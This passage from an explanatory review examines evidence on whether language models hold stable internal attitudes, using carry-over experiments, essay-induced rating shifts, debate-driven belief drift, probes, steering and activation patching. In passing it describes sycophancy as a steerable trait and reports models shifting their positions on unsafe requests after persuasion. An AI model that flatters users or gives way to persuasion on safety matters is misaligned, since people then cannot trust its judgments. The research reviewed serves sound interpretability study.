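| Ask for a different kind of reply, such as a budget for the aquarium | Carry-over disappears | Carry-over remains if the position clearly applies | Carry-over remains |

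Deleting a model's whole first answer is less informative than having a person forget theirs. A person whose evaluation has changed may keep the new one after forgetting what they said. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so deleting the answer removes its effect on later answers, whatever the reason for that effect. The deletion can therefore show how much later answers depend on the transcript, but it cannot show why they depend on it.

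### Hiding an answer or attributing it to another model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used several of these controls. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then let it change its answer. In some conversations the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". They read the model's initial confidence from its token probabilities, so this measurement left no trace in the conversation.

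The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was shown and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With no advice, the model never changed an answer that was shown. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave no new information about the city.

To test for copying, Kumaran and colleagues used an easier task, deciding which of two numbers was even. The model switched away from the answer it was shown 74.5% of the time when they had replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they showed it its own correct answer. This rules out copying regardless of the question, but a weaker tendency to copy could still affect harder questions. For example, suppose that seeing an answer adds 2 to its log-odds. After being shown the wrong answer, a model would still choose the correct number with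 probability 0.95 if its initial log-odds were 5, but would choose the correct latitude with probability only 0.18 if its initial log-odds were 0.5.

Attributing the answer to someone else is a better test. When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). The model could still have copied the same letter, so copying alone cannot explain the original effect. This is good evidence that the model was keeping to an answer presented as its own.

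The model doesn't need to have produced that position. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models multiple-choice questions with one of the four options given as the answer, and asked how confident they were that it was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. They tested all four options, so many of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen, which means the effect doesn't depend on any memory of having decided.

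Both studies used factual questions, and the results may differ for values. A question about zoos has no agreed answer for the model to return to, but developers may have trained it to respond in a certain way. Armstrong found that an inserted "Yes" or "No" also shifted answers to related questions about topics such as sports and animals, so carry-over is not limited to factual questions the model is unsure about.

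The results with hidden answers are also evidence that something persists without the transcript. When Gemma received no advice and could not see its first answer, it changed that answer more often if its initial confidence had been low. The conversation contained no record of that confidence, so the question must have made the model similarly uncertain again. A latent state in the weights would produce this result, at least for factual questions.

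### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

People sometimes adopt a view after arguing for it, especially if they believe they chose to do so. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o for the same pattern. The model wrote 50 positive essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 negative ones and 50 about a statistical topic, each in its own conversation. After each essay, it rated Putin on four seven-point questions. The researchers described the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model to rely on its broad knowledge, not on the essay.

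The essays still had a large effect. Ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a positive essay than after the statistical one, and about one standard deviation lower after a negative essay. Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are much larger than in experiments on people, but the comparison is misleading because standardised effects depend on how much the answers vary within each group. One model answering repeatedly tends to vary less than a group of people with different opinions of Putin, so the same shift in points produces a larger standardised effect.

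A second experiment, with 900 conversations, compared an order to write a particular essay with an instruction that GPT-4o could choose freely, although one kind would be more useful. Relative to the statistical essays, the ratings changed as follows, in standard deviations:

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Negative | −0.81 | −1.09 |

About three quarters of the shift therefore occurred without choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that the tone of earlier text may explain part of the effect, but they take the increase under choice as evidence of something that functions like a human self. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and positivity, and differences in these ratings did not explain the increase.

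In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment three times, with essays written by either the model or the user. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in every case, so an essay can affect the ratings even if the model didn't write it. But the effect may not be equally large in both conditions, and these experiments did not vary choice. Cummins and colleagues argue that models often react strongly to small changes in a prompt, so the extra effect of choice need not involve a self. Researchers could check this by comparing the choice instruction with wording changes unrelated to choice.

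In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and offer new data against the critique.

The essay results may seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, where an answer attributed to another model had no effect. The results may differ because an essay's arguments and praise can influence a rating whoever wrote them, while a single-letter answer gives no reasons. An essay's tone could also change ratings without changing the model's evaluation of Putin. Researchers could test this by also asking the model to rate an unrelated leader. A positive tone should raise both ratings, whereas a changed evaluation of Putin should raise only his and also affect answers in other formats, such as advice on sanctions.

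### Debates and long documents

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' stated positions change over longer conversations. Two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer, and the researchers asked for their positions before and after. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model set out to persuade it with factual information, GPT-5 changed 72.7%.

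These figures probably overstate how easily models change their views in general. Geng and colleagues selected cases on which different models tended to disagree, and models may be close to undecided on many of those. Some answers would also change if the researchers just repeated the question. On the unsafe requests, a "belief" is partly the model's decision about whether to help.

They also tested the models' behaviour, for example by having them choose between tools that implied different positions. After a debate, GPT-5's behaviour changed in 40.6% of cases, less than its stated positions did, while Claude's changed in 40.0%, more than its stated positions did. If a single changed evaluation had caused both kinds of change, the two measures should have moved together more closely, although answers may also be easier to change in one task than in the other.

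Models' answers also shifted without anyone trying to persuade them. After models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, between 6.7% and 27.2% of their answers to 51 political questions changed, generally towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues then masked the sentences most relevant to each question. For Grok 4 and three conservative texts, 90% of answers shifted after the full text and 83% to 90% after the masked version. They conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than specific information about the topic.

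That conclusion is too strong for Grok 4, because the relevant sentences alone could produce most of the effect, as could the rest of the text without them. The ten most relevant sentences shifted 77% of its answers, and the 50 most relevant shifted 90%. The arguments may have persuaded the model, or a small amount of conservative writing may have been enough to make it continue in a conservative voice.

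Repeating a claim without giving reasons has a more limited effect. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question, followed by many copies of the same assertion. Some answers changed almost immediately, some only after many copies, and others never. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's internal state approaches a limit as the number of copies grows.

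This happens because attention, the operation through which each token uses information from earlier ones, takes a weighted average. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each copy of the repeated assertion has a value of 4, and that the rest of the text has a value of 0 and as much total weight as ten copies. One copy then gives an average of 0.36, ten give 2 and a hundred give 3.6. Thirty copies are enough if the answer changes at 3, but no number is enough if it changes at 5, because the average always stays below 4.

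An answer that stays the same under unlimited repetition is persistent in one respect, since repetition alone is no reason to change it. But a strong preference for an option's letter could persist in the same way, so researchers still have to swap the labels.

### Probes, steering and patching

Editing a conversation can show what influences an answer, but a stable attitude requires a common internal cause, which researchers have to look for inside the model. They use three main methods to study the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates for each token.

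A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from the activations. To build one for a model's view of captive animals, a researcher would:

1. Give the model many descriptions of zoos, farms and aquariums, and measure how often it chooses each one.
2. Record the activation at one place in the network as the model reads each description.
3. Find a set of multipliers, one for each number in the activation, such that the weighted sum predicts the model's choices.
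4. Test the formula on new descriptions.

The multipliers define a direction in the space of possible activations. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but if one had only two, 2 and 1, and the multipliers were 0.8 and −0.3, the score would be (0.8 × 2) + (−0.3 × 1) = 1.3.

A probe's success shows that the activation contains information about the choice, but not that the model uses this information. Steering tests whether the model uses it by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes this test for a choice between a guaranteed reward of 50 and a 50% chance of a larger reward. A probe learns to predict which option the model will take. The researchers then look for the size of the larger reward at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. If steering lowered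 that size from 100 to 80, the model would have become more willing to gamble. This measure can reveal a gradual change even if the model is nearly certain of most individual choices.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a description of a zoo where the elephants pace in small cages, then on one where they roam freely. If copying an activation from the first run into the second makes the model condemn the second zoo, that activation carries information that influences the verdict. Unlike steering, which can push activations to values that no text would produce, patching uses values the model calculated from a real description. But a patch may also carry over other information, such as the size of the cages, so the researcher has to compare it with patches from different kinds of text.

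A direction that predicts behaviour well may be poor at changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probe directions with the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text. The two directions were 63 to 75 degrees apart, and the probe's had a weaker effect on behaviour when the researchers limited side effects, possibly because a probe can use some activation values only to cancel out noise in others. A model could therefore have an internal evaluation even if steering has little effect, because the researcher may have steered in the wrong direction.

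### Directions for politics, character and preference

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked models to write as members of the United States Congress. They trained probes to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale derived from voting records. The same probes could also estimate the political slant of news outlets, and steering made the models' own text more liberal or more conservative.

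This is good evidence that the models represent political perspectives in an organised way and use that information when they write, but weak evidence that they have political attitudes. A model needs to represent how the two parties differ in order to imitate both, and steering may only change which politician it imitates.

Work on character traits has a similar limitation. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's average activations when it showed a trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, with its average activations when it did not. Adding the difference between the two averages to the model's activations strengthened the trait. A character trait can be a common cause of answers on many subjects, but it is too general to be an attitude towards zoos.

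Preferences between outcomes come closer to being internal attitudes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' preferences, then trained probes to predict those utilities from the models' activations. The probes were more accurate for larger models, but this could be because larger models better understand which outcomes people usually welcome. The same explanation could apply to the utilities themselves.

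*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a more demanding test with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The models chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, adjusted it on another 1,000 and tested it on a further 1,000. They then examined whether the probe's direction predicted preferences across tasks and contexts, whether a task's score changed when the model's evaluation of that task changed, and whether steering along the direction changed the model's choices. They conclude that the direction represents an evaluation.

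Tests that keep the task the same but change how the model evaluates it are especially useful, because a probe that had only learned to recognise the topic would give the same score both times. The preferences may still belong to a persona, though, because personas with opposite attitudes can share one internal mechanism.

### What a probe may find instead

A common problem is that a probe meant to detect preferences may detect topic instead. If a model likes writing poems and dislikes filling in spreadsheets, a probe can predict most of the model's choices by detecting poetry. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on different kinds of poem, or on topics absent from the probe's training examples.

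A probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give. Just before a model writes "No", its activations must contain whatever makes "No" probable, whether or not that comes from a view of zoos. Reading the activations before the question appears helps avoid this, as does swapping the words or letters that stand for each verdict.

Even when a probe for "good" and "bad" outcomes gives the expected answer, it might have detected only the model's encoded information about what people usually say. To distinguish this from the model's own attitudes, researchers need cases where the model's choices differ from the popular view.

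A direction inside a model that is linked to its trained preferences may also represent other things. In *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers trained 50 models to pick one word over several others, and the preferred word then scored higher on an internal value axis. But steering along that axis also changed how confident the models said they were and how often they went back to correct their reasoning. A change on this axis could therefore mean that a model likes something more, or that it expects its current approach to succeed.

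Some researchers have another model check what a direction does. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a judge model compared responses steered in different directions and picked the one that showed more of the intended state. It was right in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and concept, with a median of 82%. This confirms that steering changed the responses as intended, but not that the direction represents a state the model normally uses to evaluate things, because steering could have changed only the tone.

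### A standard for an internal attitude

To count as an attitude towards zoos, an internal variable should predict the model's answers across different wordings, question orders and response formats. Changing it should shift all of those answers in a way that fits a single evaluation of zoos, and should have much less effect on unrelated answers, such as whether Paris is the capital of France.

For example, suppose a model says "yes" half the time when asked whether zoos are wrong, and half the time when asked whether they are acceptable. A researcher then steers it by −1 or +1 in log-odds. The possible results include:

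| What the direction represents | "Yes" to "Are zoos wrong?" | "Yes" to "Are zoos acceptable?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition to zoos | 73% | 27% |
| A tendency to say "no" | 27% | 27% |
| A tendency to say "yes" | 73% | 73% |

Asking only the first question would make a tendency to say "yes" look like opposition to zoos. Opposition should also affect replies that contain neither "yes" nor "no".

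The experiments on task preferences come closest to this standard, because they combine prediction in new contexts, changes in the evaluation of the same task, and steering. For an attitude towards zoos, the probe would also have to work in formats absent from its training, such as free text. A researcher could train it on yes/no questions, use it to predict travel advice, and then check whether changing the variable changes both the answers and the advice.

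If a linear probe failed to find such a variable, that would be weaker evidence. The model might represent its evaluation in a more complicated way, or use several mechanisms that usually produce the same result. An attitude could then pass the behavioural tests without having one simple internal cause.

### What "built on the fly" means for a network

A language model's weights persist, but it computes its activations anew each time, so in that sense it constructs every answer when questioned. If the model has a stable attitude toward zoos, its weights produce similar internal evaluations from many different texts about them. If its attitude depends heavily on context, the same weights produce different evaluations when the wording brings up different considerations.

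Within a conversation, some activations also last for a while in a cache, a store of intermediate calculations. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used this cache to separate the effects of activations from those of the visible text. The researchers steered seven models so that one of two meaningless "zones" became associated with a positive or negative internal pattern, then switched the steering off and let each model choose between the zones.

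Some of the effect came from what the models wrote about each zone. But the choices still shifted when the models had written all the text without steering and the researchers added the pattern only while building the cache. The text was therefore identical in every condition, but a stronger pattern still produced a larger shift. This is direct evidence that an internal evaluation can persist within a conversation and affect a later choice without appearing in the text.

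The effect was almost absent in a base model and appeared during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so that training may have taught the model to use these patterns when it chooses. The researchers supplied the pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that models normally have such feelings about a zone.

In ordinary use, nobody alters the cache, so it holds only what the same weights would recompute from the same text. If a model opposes zoos again in a new conversation that contains none of the old text, that opposition must come from its weights and the new prompt.
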